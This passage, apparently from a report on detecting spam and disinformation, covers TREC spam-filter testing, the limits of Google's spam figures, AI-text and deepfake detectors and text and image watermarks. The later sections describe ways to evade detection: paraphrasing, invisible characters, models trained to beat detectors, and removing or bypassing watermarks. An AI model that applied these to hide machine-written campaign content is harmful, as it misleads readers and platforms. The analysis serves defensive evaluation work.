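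The organisers also tried a combined score, which averages the two error rates on a logarithmic scale. IBM's filter and a program named dbacl tied at 0.69%, even though IBM's filter wrongly blocked 2.38% of legitimate mail and dbacl only 0.51%. That difference matters to users, who could miss an important message such as a job offer.

### The TREC spam track

Spam filters are hard to compare fairly because few people will let strangers read their mail. Cormack founded a spam track at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government-supported programme for testing search and text-sorting methods. The track ran from 2005 to 2007.

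The track's software gave each filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter returned a verdict and a score, then received the correct answer before the next message, as if a user had corrected every mistake immediately. The filter had no internet access, so it could not look up senders on a blocklist. The organisers reported separate error rates for spam and legitimate mail.

In 2005 the organisers tested 53 filters on 318,482 messages in four collections. The public collection combined legitimate mail from the Enron archive with recent spam, altered to look as if Enron's staff had received it in 2001 and 2002. The organisers checked the word lists that two filters had learned from this collection for traces of the forgery, and removed clues such as incorrect daylight saving times. The other three collections were the real mail of three people, known as Mr X, S.B. and T.M.,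 who ran the developers' filters themselves and returned only the results. Developers had to submit their filters before they saw the public collection, so they could not adjust them to fit it.

The leading filter in 2005 was a compression model by Andrej Bratko of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. On the public collection, it missed 1.78% of spam at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 9.89% at 0.01%. On the three private collections, it missed between 9.7% and 12.1% at the 0.1% rate. Cormack and Lynam found the public and private results broadly comparable, but at that rate the public mail was clearly easier for Bratko's filter. The private figures are imprecise because 0.1% of S.B.'s legitimate mail is only six messages.

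The common open-source filters did well in the tests, though not as well as some other reports had suggested, and better than others had. IBM's developers learned from the tests that their filter failed on every message larger than 100 kilobytes.

Real users do not correct every mistake immediately, so the later tests gave filters delayed or incomplete feedback. In 2006, the filters received the correct answers after an average delay of 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days of mail, according to Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*. NIST's *Proceedings* (2007) describe another test in which some users never reported any errors.

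The next table shows how much this mattered for one filter in 2007. It uses NIST's *wat* results, which cover the University of Waterloo's entries. The collection held about 25,000 legitimate messages and 50,000 spam messages.

| Feedback to the filter | Spam missed at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer, immediately | 0.30% | 99.994% |
| Answers after a delay | 1.58% | 99.990% |
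| Answers from only some users | 8.72% | 99.949% |

The filter missed 29 times as much spam with the worst feedback as with the best, while its area under the ROC curve fell by less than 0.05 percentage points. It was a simple program of about 100 lines that examined sequences of four characters instead of whole words. Cormack reports in *University of Waterloo Participation in the TREC 2007 Spam Track* that combining it with a compression model gave better results. According to NIST's figures, the combination missed 0.24% of spam with ideal feedback, but 8.70% when only some users reported errors. Cormack coordinated the track and also took part that year, although all the filters ran on the same messages with the same software.

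Even this collection was too small for the strictest settings, because a false positive rate of 0.01% means wrongly flagging only two or three of its legitimate messages. The simple filter's estimated miss rate at that setting was 3.94%, with a confidence range from 0.28% to 37.30%. A tester therefore needs a very large number of honest examples to show that a detector rarely flags honest people.

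The 2007 track also tested filters that could request only a limited number of labels. Sculley and Wachman of Tufts University built a filter that requested labels mainly for messages that were hard to classify, and it came close to the results of full feedback with a small fraction of the labels. A similar method could help against misinformation, where an investigator may need hours to label one account.

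Lynam (2009) argues in a doctoral thesis that this kind of standard testing led to substantially better filters. In the best results on TREC's public collections, the share of spam missed fell from 1.78% in 2005 to 0.24% in 2007, both at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But the mail was different each year, so one cannot tell from these figures how much of the gain came from better filters.

### Good results on old mail

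*The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) found that newer mail was no harder to classify than older mail, even though spammers had been studying filters for years, and concluded that spammers had not defeated content filters. The closest comparison used two samples of Mr X's mail, one from 2003–04 and one from 2005–06, with the same number of messages and the same share of spam. Compression filters from Bratko's institute had an area under the ROC curve of 99.93% on the older sample and 99.92% on the newer one, though their performance at strict settings could still have differed.

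Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman contrast this result with two of their findings that seem to contradict it. Filters did much worse when their training mail was a few weeks old, and spammers at Hotmail got around within a week some techniques that had worked on old mail.

This is probably partly because TREC's filters kept learning. When a new trick appeared in the mail, the filter received the correct answers for the first few examples and could recognise the rest. Comparing old and new mail therefore tested how well a method kept up with change, and spam in 2006 was apparently no harder to keep up with than spam in 2003. A filter that is trained once and never updated has to classify new tricks without any examples of them.

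Recorded mail also cannot reproduce how spammers reacted to the filters at Hotmail. The spammers who wrote to Mr X had never seen the filters that TREC later tested on their messages. Suppose a researcher notices that most spam has the date in an odd format, and builds a filter that looks for it. The filter would do well on years of old mail, because spammers had no reason to change the format. Once Hotmail installed it, spammers who tested their messages on Hotmail accounts would find them blocked, and could correct the date in an afternoon.

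An ordinary person's mailbox also gives a poor idea of what a large provider faces. Goodman and colleagues point out that spammers use different techniques on different recipients and aim some attacks specifically at the largest services.

A fixed collection of messages can show which of two methods learns more from it, and it lets other people check a developer's claims, but it can't show how long the better method will keep its advantage once opponents can test their messages against it. Failure on a fixed collection is therefore more informative than success. A detector that misses last year's campaigns is unlikely to catch next year's, but one that catches them all may be relying on a habit the operators can easily drop.

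Researchers did try to test spam filters in more realistic conditions. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) describes plans for a "Live Spam Challenge", in which filters would compete on live mail for 24 hours. Live mail contains spammers' newest tricks, but one day gives them little time to notice a new filter and adapt.

### What Google's 99.9% and 99% count

Kumaran wrote in 2023 that Gmail stops "more than 99.9%" of spam, phishing and malware from reaching inboxes. Google produced this figure itself and did not explain its method. The percentage depends on how many bad messages got through. Google can count only those that users reported or its own systems recognised later, so a phishing message that was never recognised would not lower the figure.

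If the claim covers the same mail as the nearly 15 billion messages Gmail blocks each day, it could still be true with up to about 15 million bad messages reaching inboxes daily.

Most of the messages in such a count are probably crude bulk mail, so the percentage mainly measures how well Gmail handles the easiest cases. In the outside tests described earlier, Gmail stopped almost all of the Storm botnet's pharmacy mail but only 14% of the phishing messages written with GPT-4. The percentage also counts every message equally, so letting through one convincing message to a finance director barely changes it if Gmail blocks a million copies of a pill advertisement.

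The percentage can also rise without benefiting users. Suppose a filter blocks 5 billion spam messages a day and lets 10 million through, a success rate of 99.8%. If spammers send another 5 billion crude messages a day and the filter blocks them all, the rate rises to 99.9%, but users receive as much spam as before. The percentage also leaves out false positives, so a filter that blocked every message, including legitimate ones, would score 100%.

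For web search, Google (2022) said SpamBrain's ability to identify disruptive behaviour had helped keep "more than 99% of searches spam-free". This is a percentage of searches, not of pages or messages. Google did not say how many results it checked for each search, or whether people or SpamBrain judged them. If SpamBrain judged them, every spam page it missed would have counted as clean.

Counting searches also gives the most weight to popular ones. Suppose 90% of searches are for well-known names, such as a bank's, and never return spam. Google could then keep 99% of all searches free of spam even if one in ten of the remaining searches returned some. Invernizzi and colleagues had found cloaking in more than a tenth of their search results for risky terms, which would be compatible with that figure.

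The percentage also depends on how Google defines spam. The same announcement discusses manipulative pages that narrowly avoid breaking Google's guidelines as a problem "besides spam", so a search that returned ten of these pages might have counted as spam-free. Google can change the percentage by changing its rules, since pages it had tolerated become spam when a new policy takes effect.

Some of the figures Google reported are hard to interpret. It said it caught 200 times as many spam sites in 2021 as when it started nearly two decades earlier, but the web had also grown enormously. It also reported 40% fewer scam results without saying how many there had been.

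Both percentages may well be true. TREC's private collections suggest one way to check the Gmail figure without publishing anybody's mail. Outside auditors could design the sample and the measuring software, and Google could run the test on its own machines and release only the totals. People, perhaps the recipients, would still have to judge some of the delivered messages.

### Complaints, raters, audits and the spammer's income

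User complaints are easy to collect and arrive quickly, but users overlook a lot of spam. Mr X reported the mistakes he noticed to his spam filter. When Cormack and Lynam rechecked his 49,086 messages, they found 421 spam messages that his reports had left labelled as legitimate. If they had used his labels, a perfect filter would have seemed to block about 4.5% of his legitimate mail. Complaints are an even worse measure of wrongly blocked messages, because people rarely look through their spam folders.

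Opponents can also file false complaints. A campaign could ask its supporters to report a critic's honest posts as spam, or use its own accounts to mark its messages as wanted. A provider that measured success by a fall in complaints would have a reason to make the report button harder to find.

Hotmail's daily volunteers were a better source than complaints, because Hotmail asked them about a particular message even if they would not have complained about it. Their answers can reveal spam that they would otherwise have deleted without reporting, but not a false story that they believe.

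Trained raters can check facts that an ordinary reader would not, but they also disagree. Cormack (2006), in *Email Spam Filtering*, estimates that people disagree about perhaps as many as 3% of messages. That is 30 times a false positive rate of 0.1%, so a filter's measured error rate can depend on who settled the doubtful cases. Leaving those cases out would make every filter look better than it is, and TREC's organisers refused to do so. Instead, they rechecked each message that a filter classified differently from its existing label. This process would have missed any mistake shared by the label and all the filters. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *SpamOrHam*, describes a more independent check, a website where volunteers reclassified the messages in TREC's 2005 public collection.

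Raters also need large samples to find what a detector missed. In the example of a million posts, the detector leaves 981,100 unflagged, and 1,000 of these belong to the campaign. A rater who checked 1,000 random unflagged posts would expect to find about one. If the rater found none, the network might wrongly conclude that the detector missed nothing.

Outside audits remove the company's control over the definition and the count, but the auditor has to choose what to test. That choice helps explain why NewsGuard reached such different conclusions from Alyukov and colleagues about chatbots and the Pravda network. A company that knows the questions in advance can also prepare for an audit, for example by blocking the few sites the auditor is likely to ask about. TREC reduced this risk by collecting the filters before it released the public mail and by never releasing the private mail.

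Measuring spammers' income avoids many of these problems, because a provider cannot improve the figure by redefining spam or hiding the button for reporting it. Income also reflects the effect of messages that no filter or user recognised as spam. But it is hard to observe. The researchers who studied Storm had to infiltrate a criminal network, and even then they counted only 28 attempted purchases. Later researchers estimated counterfeit shops' sales from their order numbers, which a seller could easily falsify by skipping some.

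Spammers' income can also fall for reasons that have little to do with safety. When spammers moved from selling pills to fraud, anyone tracking only pill sales would have counted the change as a success.

An influence campaign with a wealthy sponsor may have no income to track. Investigators could instead track what contractors charge for a placed article or an established account. A rising price might mean that platforms were closing accounts faster, or that more customers were buying.

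## Detecting AI-generated text, images and voices

Like a spam filter, a detector of AI-generated text scores the text it receives, but it looks for signs of how the text was produced rather than learning what recipients don't want. It can measure how predictable the words are, learn from labelled examples, or compare the passage with a record of what a model has written.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

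A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually picking a likely one. A second model can measure how well it would have predicted each word of the finished passage, usually with a score called perplexity. If it typically gave the actual next word a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. People tend to choose less predictable words than language models do. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports a median perplexity of about 11 for ChatGPT's answers to a set of questions and 44 for people's answers.

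An odd topic also raises perplexity. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) gives the example of a GPT-4 passage about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Those words rarely appear together, and the commercial detector GPTZero gave only a 49.71% chance that a machine had written the passage. Binoculars, the detector that DeGenTWeb used to classify websites, corrects for this:

Binoculars score = log of the text's perplexity ÷ log of its cross-perplexity

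Cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's predictions are according to a second, similar model at each point in the passage. It doesn't depend on which word actually comes next, but an odd topic raises it too. Suppose the capybara passage has a log-perplexity of 3.0 and a log cross-perplexity of 3.6, which gives a Binoculars score of 3.0 / 3.6, or 0.83. A person's football report might have 2.7 for both, which gives a score of 1. Perplexity alone would make the capybara passage look more human than the football report, but its lower Binoculars score correctly suggests that a machine wrote it.

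Binoculars needs no training examples, but it works poorly on short text. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) tested nine detectors on passages that 11 models had written in imitation of human examples. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars caught fewer than half of the machine-written tweets, as did every other detector except Pangram, a commercial one.

Detection also depends on which model generated the text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) report that the Binoculars detector separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but did worse than guessing on text from an older open model that sampled its words more randomly. Rewording can also make text harder to detect, because less common synonyms make a passage less predictable without changing its meaning.

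### Learning from examples

Trained classifiers work more like Hotmail's spam filter. Developers collect passages by people and by models, then adjust a neural network until its scores separate the two. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains that Pangram pairs its human examples with closely matching machine-written ones, which makes it harder for the classifier to tell them apart by topic. Thorat and Caines report that Pangram also looks for passages its detector misclassifies and retrains on them.

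A classifier can still learn an incidental difference between human and machine text. Chatbots tend to give longer answers than people do, so a careless developer could train it to detect long answers instead. To avoid this, Baidya and colleagues matched human and machine answers to within 20% of each other's length. Their March 2026 benchmark used 23,363 pairs of human and ChatGPT answers, many on formal subjects, and 15,000 pairs of conversational answers by people and Mistral-7B, a small model.

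RoBERTa, the best neural classifier tested, had an area under the ROC curve of 99.94% when trained and tested on the ChatGPT pairs. On the conversational pairs the area was still 97.4%, but accuracy fell from 96.8% to 79.7%. RoBERTa still gave most machine answers higher scores than human ones, but many human answers also scored above the threshold for being labelled machine-written. Another classifier, DeBERTa, fell to an accuracy of 57.3%, not much better than chance.

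The researchers then tested the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's text on answers from five other models. A new kind of writing reduced performance more than a new model did. On the same set of questions, RoBERTa kept an area of at least 97.6% for every model, but on the conversational questions, DeBERTa's area fell to between 50% and 61%.

Baidya and colleagues also had a small language model rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each set in the benchmark, first lightly and then heavily. They state that light rewriting never made the answers harder to detect, but in their own results it lowered the area under the curve for the classifier DistilBERT from 99.0% to 95.1% on the first set. After heavy rewriting, DistilBERT caught 67.5% of the answers, down from 99.5%, while RoBERTa still caught 91%. All the generators were small or old, and the human answers were not rewritten.

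A detector's perfect score on a fixed collection is weak evidence of how well it will work on other writing. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the winning team separated *New York Times* articles from machine-written counterparts almost without error, but the same six models had generated the machine-written texts for both training and testing. Thorat and Caines trained a classifier that did well on student essays from their own collection but, even at its best setting, wrongly flagged 91% of human-written essays from elsewhere. A version they trained to rank machine text above human text, with an emphasis on low false positive rates, wrongly flagged only 0.66% of those essays and caught about as many machine-written ones as the first.

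### Looking up stored outputs

A company that runs a language model could store everything the model writes. To check a suspicious passage, it would search the store for the passage closest in meaning and report how similar the two are. Shill and Nandi credit Krishna and colleagues with proposing this in 2023 as a defence against paraphrasing. The method resembles the spam filters that matched new mail against known spam, but it is harder to evade by rewording because it compares meanings instead of exact words.

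Look-up can only find text that somebody has stored, so it can't recognise the output of a model that an operator runs privately. A social network would also need access to the records of every major AI company, which would include many people's private conversations. Short, honest posts could be mistaken for AI-generated text, because a model has probably already written something very close to a genuine report that a polling station has closed.

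### Asking a general-purpose model

General-purpose chatbots now compete with specialized detectors of AI-generated text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (December 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave general-purpose models one passage at a time and asked who came up with its ideas and who wrote its prose. On 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

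The models did worse when a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose. The table shows how often each detector was right about the prose in a smaller sample of 860 documents.

| Ideas | Prose | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Pangram 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| AI | Person | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
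| Person | AI | 81.2% | 78.6% | Not scored |

The researchers left Pangram out of the last row because it uses a different definition of AI text. The test collections treat human text as AI prose once it has passed through a model, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only if the editing was heavier.

These results are a large change from 2024, when GPT-4o labelled the prose correctly only 55% of the time. The newer models may have been trained on the public test collections, but their labels also matched Pangram's on 93% to 98% of 1,000 news articles published after the models were released. Matching Pangram is weaker evidence of accuracy than correctly labelling text whose author is known, since Pangram and the models could make the same mistake.

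General-purpose models can also explain their judgments and sometimes identify a text's source. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 20% of texts by models from eight other labs, so operators who use lesser-known models would be harder to trace. Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. This ability could help investigators connect a campaign's accounts, but it could also expose an anonymous whistleblower.

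### Altering human text as well

Most tests of evasion edit the machine-written text but not the human text, which can make a detector look better than it is. If the edits leave marks of their own, the detector may be picking up those marks rather than signs of machine writing. Honest people also make such edits when they correct their grammar, reformat documents or paste text containing characters they can't see.

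In October 2026, Shill and Nandi applied the same alterations to human and machine-written text. They tested nine detectors on two collections totaling 2,880 human and 1,440 machine-written originals, and set each detector to flag 1% of unaltered human text. Altering only the machine-written text raised the area under the ROC curve in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration, and 31 of these gains were significant. None remained significant once they altered the human text in the same way.

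The next table shows how one alteration that readers cannot see affects the detectors' results on the first collection. The log-likelihood detector measures how predictable a text is, while RADAR and RoBERTa are trained classifiers.

| Detector | Area, unaltered text | Area, only machine text altered | Area, both altered | Altered human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 75% | 99.6% | 58% | 98% |
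| Binoculars | 85% | 99% | 65% | 62% |
| RADAR | 87% | 96% | 57% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 72% | 2% | 47% | 0% |

On the second collection, the log-likelihood detector and a closely related one flagged all 1,440 human texts that had been altered with invisible characters. This is a worst case, and basic cleaning undoes the edit. After cleaning, log-likelihood's false positive rate on the first collection fell from 98% back to 1%. A developer who skips this step could accuse almost everyone whose text contains the same characters.

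Cleaning could not undo changes in wording. When about a fifth of the words were replaced by synonyms, Binoculars caught 30% of machine text, down from 74%. With paraphrasing, as with spam filters, the area under the curve did not reflect performance at the setting that mattered. The area rose from 85% to 93%, but at the 1% setting Binoculars caught 68% of machine texts, down from 74%.

The texts date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the nine detectors was a current commercial one, so the exact figures may not apply to today's products. But one-sided testing is flawed whichever product is tested.

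### Images, video and cloned voices

An image detector takes a picture's pixels and returns a score. Most are trained classifiers that look for small irregularities left by a generator. Video detectors either score separate frames and average the results or examine how the picture changes between frames. Detectors for cloned voices take a recording and usually convert it into a chart of the pitches present at each moment.

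All of these can fail on a new generator, or when compression removes the traces they rely on. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that differences in compression and resolution also distorted test results on GenImage, a large collection of real and generated pictures. A detector could score well there by recognising the file's quality, much as a text detector can score well by recognising an edit.

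For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 fake clips with seven recent video generators and matched them with 271 real ones. Each was a silent five-second clip of one person speaking, for example at a podium or in a studio interview. Nine published detectors had areas under the ROC curve of 76% to 94% on an older kind of fake, mainly swapped or animated faces. On the new clips, the areas were 44% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. People correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76% of the real clips.

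All nine detectors were trained on a face-swap collection released in 2019. The test therefore shows that old detectors don't transfer to fully generated video, but it doesn't measure how well a detector trained on video from these generators would do. A platform that bought a detector several years ago and never updated it would have the same problem.

The researchers made their own clips, whereas Deepfake-Eval-2024 consists of images, audio and video that people shared on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports that open detectors lost about half of their area under the curve on this material, which would leave even a near-perfect detector roughly at the level of guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Tests on shared material are more realistic, but Shykula and colleagues point out that such collections often don't record which generator made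 a fake. This makes it hard to tell whether a detector failed because of a new generator, heavy compression or something else. The 2024 results are also weak evidence about detectors or fakes made since.

### Must detection eventually fail?

Some researchers argue that detection cannot work in the long run because detectors can only use differences between human and machine writing, and there are fewer of these as models improve. *VietBinoculars* (2025) traces this view to Varshney and colleagues in 2020, and Shill and Nandi cite Sadasivan and colleagues for a more recent version.

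The overlap between human and machine-written text limits how well any detector can perform. Statisticians call the largest possible gap between a detection rate and a false positive rate the total variation distance. If better models shrink this distance to 5 percentage points, no detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts can catch more than 6% of machine-written ones.

Supporters of detection reply that a weak signal becomes stronger when many samples from one source are combined. Suppose a platform runs the detector just described on 100 posts from each account and investigates any account with at least four flagged posts. If the errors are independent, it will investigate 86% of the accounts that post only machine-written text and 1.8% of the human ones. With 300 posts and a threshold of nine flags, those figures become more than 99% and less than 0.4%. DeGenTWeb similarly gained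 accuracy by judging 15 pages of a site together.

The reply is mathematically sound, but its assumptions are hard to meet. An operator can spread posts over several hundred accounts, leaving too few on each for reliable detection unless investigators have already linked the accounts. A detector's errors on one person's posts also aren't independent. If somebody's natural style resembles a machine's, the detector will keep making the same mistake, and checking more posts will only make a false accusation look more certain.

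Thorat and Caines argue that developers have to keep improving a detector instead of expecting one design to last. They compare this to the long contest between social networks and automated accounts. Developers of AI detectors have an advantage over Hotmail, which had to wait for spam to arrive and for users to label it. Anyone with access to a new model can generate labelled examples the day it comes out.

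*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested how much retraining detectors helps. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. A detector trained on the version it was checking caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites, at a false positive rate of 1%.

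Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 model from Meta. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. A detector could therefore work well through several releases and then fail at the next, so updating it yearly would not be safe. Comparing a new model's vocabulary with that of older ones could give an early warning.

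Old models remain in use, which makes updating detectors harder. Together, the 23 specialised detectors caught nearly all AI-generated text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

The researchers also tested Pangram 3.3.2, the company's standard version in September 2026. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of AI rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Pangram has advertised 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). The results differ partly because these rewrites restated human ideas rather than being written from scratch. Pangram retired this version at the end of September, and Desai and colleagues tested a later one.

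So far, the evidence supports the optimists about ordinary output from well-known models. Text from the strongest chatbots in 2026 is much better than text from 2022 but still easy to recognise, because good writing does not have to resemble a typical person's. The pessimists have the better case when an opponent trains a model to evade detection. Shill and Nandi cite one such experiment, by Ranganath and Ramesh, in which the average detection rate fell to 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. A campaign with technical staff could do the same privately, and detector companies would have no examples to learn from until they found some of its posts.

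### Wrongly accused writers

False accusations became a prominent concern in 2023, when researchers ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of them, but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, which lowers perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

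Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that it had found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which reports this reply, raises a similar concern about autistic writers, though the earlier evidence it cites is anecdotal.

Newer results depend heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors, at their standard settings, on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers and on versions corrected by professional editors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple test of predictability. Editing raised the rate for one detector from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered it for another from 16.7% to 7.6%, although the writers and subjects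 were the same.

The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether native speakers would have fared better. One of the researchers also works for the editing company that supplied the data. But a university that chose one of the worse detectors would have accused nearly every honest author in this collection.

The leading commercial detectors do much better on clearly human text. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of about 1.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very low rates for both on application essays submitted before ChatGPT. Pangram's rate was much higher when the researchers counted the label "mixed" as an accusation. Counting "mixed" alone raised GPTZero's rate only slightly, but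 also accepting less confident verdicts raised it about tenfold. An institution that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating can therefore lose much of the protection against false accusations that makes these detectors usable.

A detector's verdict can have serious consequences. In 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS screened papers in one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. In May that year, a writer shortlisted for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI, and the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether a machine had written it. Desai and colleagues report that an investigation later cleared the author, and the story won. Accused writers can rarely disprove a score because a detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, provides no copied source to examine. Drafts and notes can help,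 but not everyone keeps them.

### AI-made does not mean deceptive

Even a perfect detector would provide only part of the information needed to defend against misinformation. Spam filters never had to determine whether a person or a program wrote a message, and Google dropped automation from its definition of spam.

Researchers also use language models honestly, for example to correct their English. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that models had written or changed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Most of those papers presumably report real work. Removing everything written with a model's help would most hurt people writing in a second language, who have the most to gain from that help.

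People can also deceive without AI. The human tweets in Thorat and Caines's collection came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed 400 people to run fake accounts around the 2016 US election. Its staff posed as ordinary left-wing and right-wing Americans and spread reports of invented crises. The researchers correctly labelled these tweets "human", so a detector scored higher when it did not flag them.

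Suppose a social network has a million posts, of which 10,000 belong to a deceptive campaign. AI wrote 80% of the campaign's posts and 10% of the honest ones. A perfect AI detector would flag 8,000 campaign posts and 99,000 honest ones, so only 7.5% of the flagged posts would belong to the campaign. It would also miss the 2,000 campaign posts that people wrote. In a naive Bayes filter, AI authorship would have a likelihood ratio of 8. AI authorship is therefore useful alongside other evidence, such as accounts that share a network or post within seconds of one another, but far too weak to justify removing a post on its own.

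AI authorship matters more when a post's value depends on a person having written it. If 300 accounts post as residents who found their polling station closed, strong evidence that one model wrote all the posts undermines the claim of 300 witnesses, but it does not show that the polling station was open.

A recording presented as evidence of a real event is a clearer case, because a generated one did not record the event. Roy and colleagues recount that in January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. A reliable voice detector could have exposed that call, but it would not have caught a skilled human impersonator reading the same script. It would also miss a genuine recording with a false date, just as an image detector would miss a real photograph of a queue presented as showing a different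 polling station.

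## Watermarks and signed records of origin

A detector that receives only a finished text or picture has to infer how somebody made it. The maker can provide better evidence, either as a watermark (a hidden statistical signal in the content) or as a signed record attached to the file. Both depend on the maker's cooperation. An AI company or a newspaper may cooperate, but the operator of a deceptive campaign usually won't.

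### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a simple text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step, a secret key and the preceding words determine a random-looking split of the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software slightly raises the model's scores for the green words before choosing the next word. If "closed" and "shut" fit a sentence about a polling station equally well but only "shut" is green, the model becomes more likely to write "shut". The lists change at every step, so readers see no pattern.

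As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, anyone who can rebuild the green lists can check a text without access to the model. The detector counts the green words and calculates a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (green words − g × T) ÷ √(g × (1 − g) × T)

T is the number of words in the text and g is the share of the vocabulary that is green. (Real systems count tokens, which can be parts of words.) Suppose a text has 200 words and half the vocabulary is green at each step. An unmarked text should contain about 100 green words. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 ÷ √50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

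*BiMark* (2025) notes that the false positive rate can therefore be calculated from the z-score rather than estimated from a collection of test essays. Someone writing in a second language may choose predictable words, but without the key, only about half of those words should be on the green list. This makes a watermark much fairer to honest writers than the detectors that wrongly flagged TOEFL essays.

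A short or rewritten text gives much weaker evidence. The table covers the case where 65% of the words were originally green and each word's list depends only on the word before it.

| Text | Green words | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unaltered | 130 | 4.2 |
| 40 words, unaltered | 26 | 1.9 |
| 200 words, every fourth word replaced | 115 | 2.1 |
| 800 words, every fourth word replaced | 460 | 4.2 |

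About one unwatermarked 40-word post in 25 would score 1.9 or higher by chance. Replacing a quarter of the words destroys half the signal, because the detector also uses each original word to rebuild the list for the next one. A platform could raise the score back to 4.2 by combining five short posts from one account, if the same watermarked model wrote all five.

A developer can also strengthen the signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z-score above 5 with as few as 35 tokens by having the model compare several possible continuations. But a stronger push towards green words can make the text less natural. It also doesn't help when the next word is nearly certain, because the watermark then has nothing to shift, according to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model.

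### SynthID-Text and Claude

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text changes how the model randomly chooses words instead of raising the scores of some words. It draws several candidates for the next word according to the model's ordinary probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, it uses a secret key and the preceding words to compute a number for each candidate, and the candidate with the higher number wins. The detector checks whether the words in a text have unusually high numbers.

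Anthropic adopted a version of this method for Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google DeepMind had tried the watermark on some of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Anthropic gives the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as an example of text that can't carry the watermark, since only one word is correct after "Principia". Light editing probably won't remove the watermark, but replacing every word will.

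A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited somebody else's. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading or formatting alone may also trigger detection.

Campaign operators can easily avoid the watermark. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run these models at home. The software that picks the next word also adds the watermark, and a user who controls that software can turn the watermark off. An operator who prefers a watermarked commercial model can have a model without a watermark reword its output.

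### Watermarks in images

Google's SynthID-Image adds a watermark to finished images. One neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels, and a second, the decoder, detects those changes. Because the encoder doesn't depend on how the picture was generated, Google can use it with any model. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. They tested a version for outside partners at a false positive rate of 0.1% and found that its watermark survived common changes, such as compression, better than those of the other methods they compared. OpenAI also uses SynthID for images, according to Android Authority (2026).

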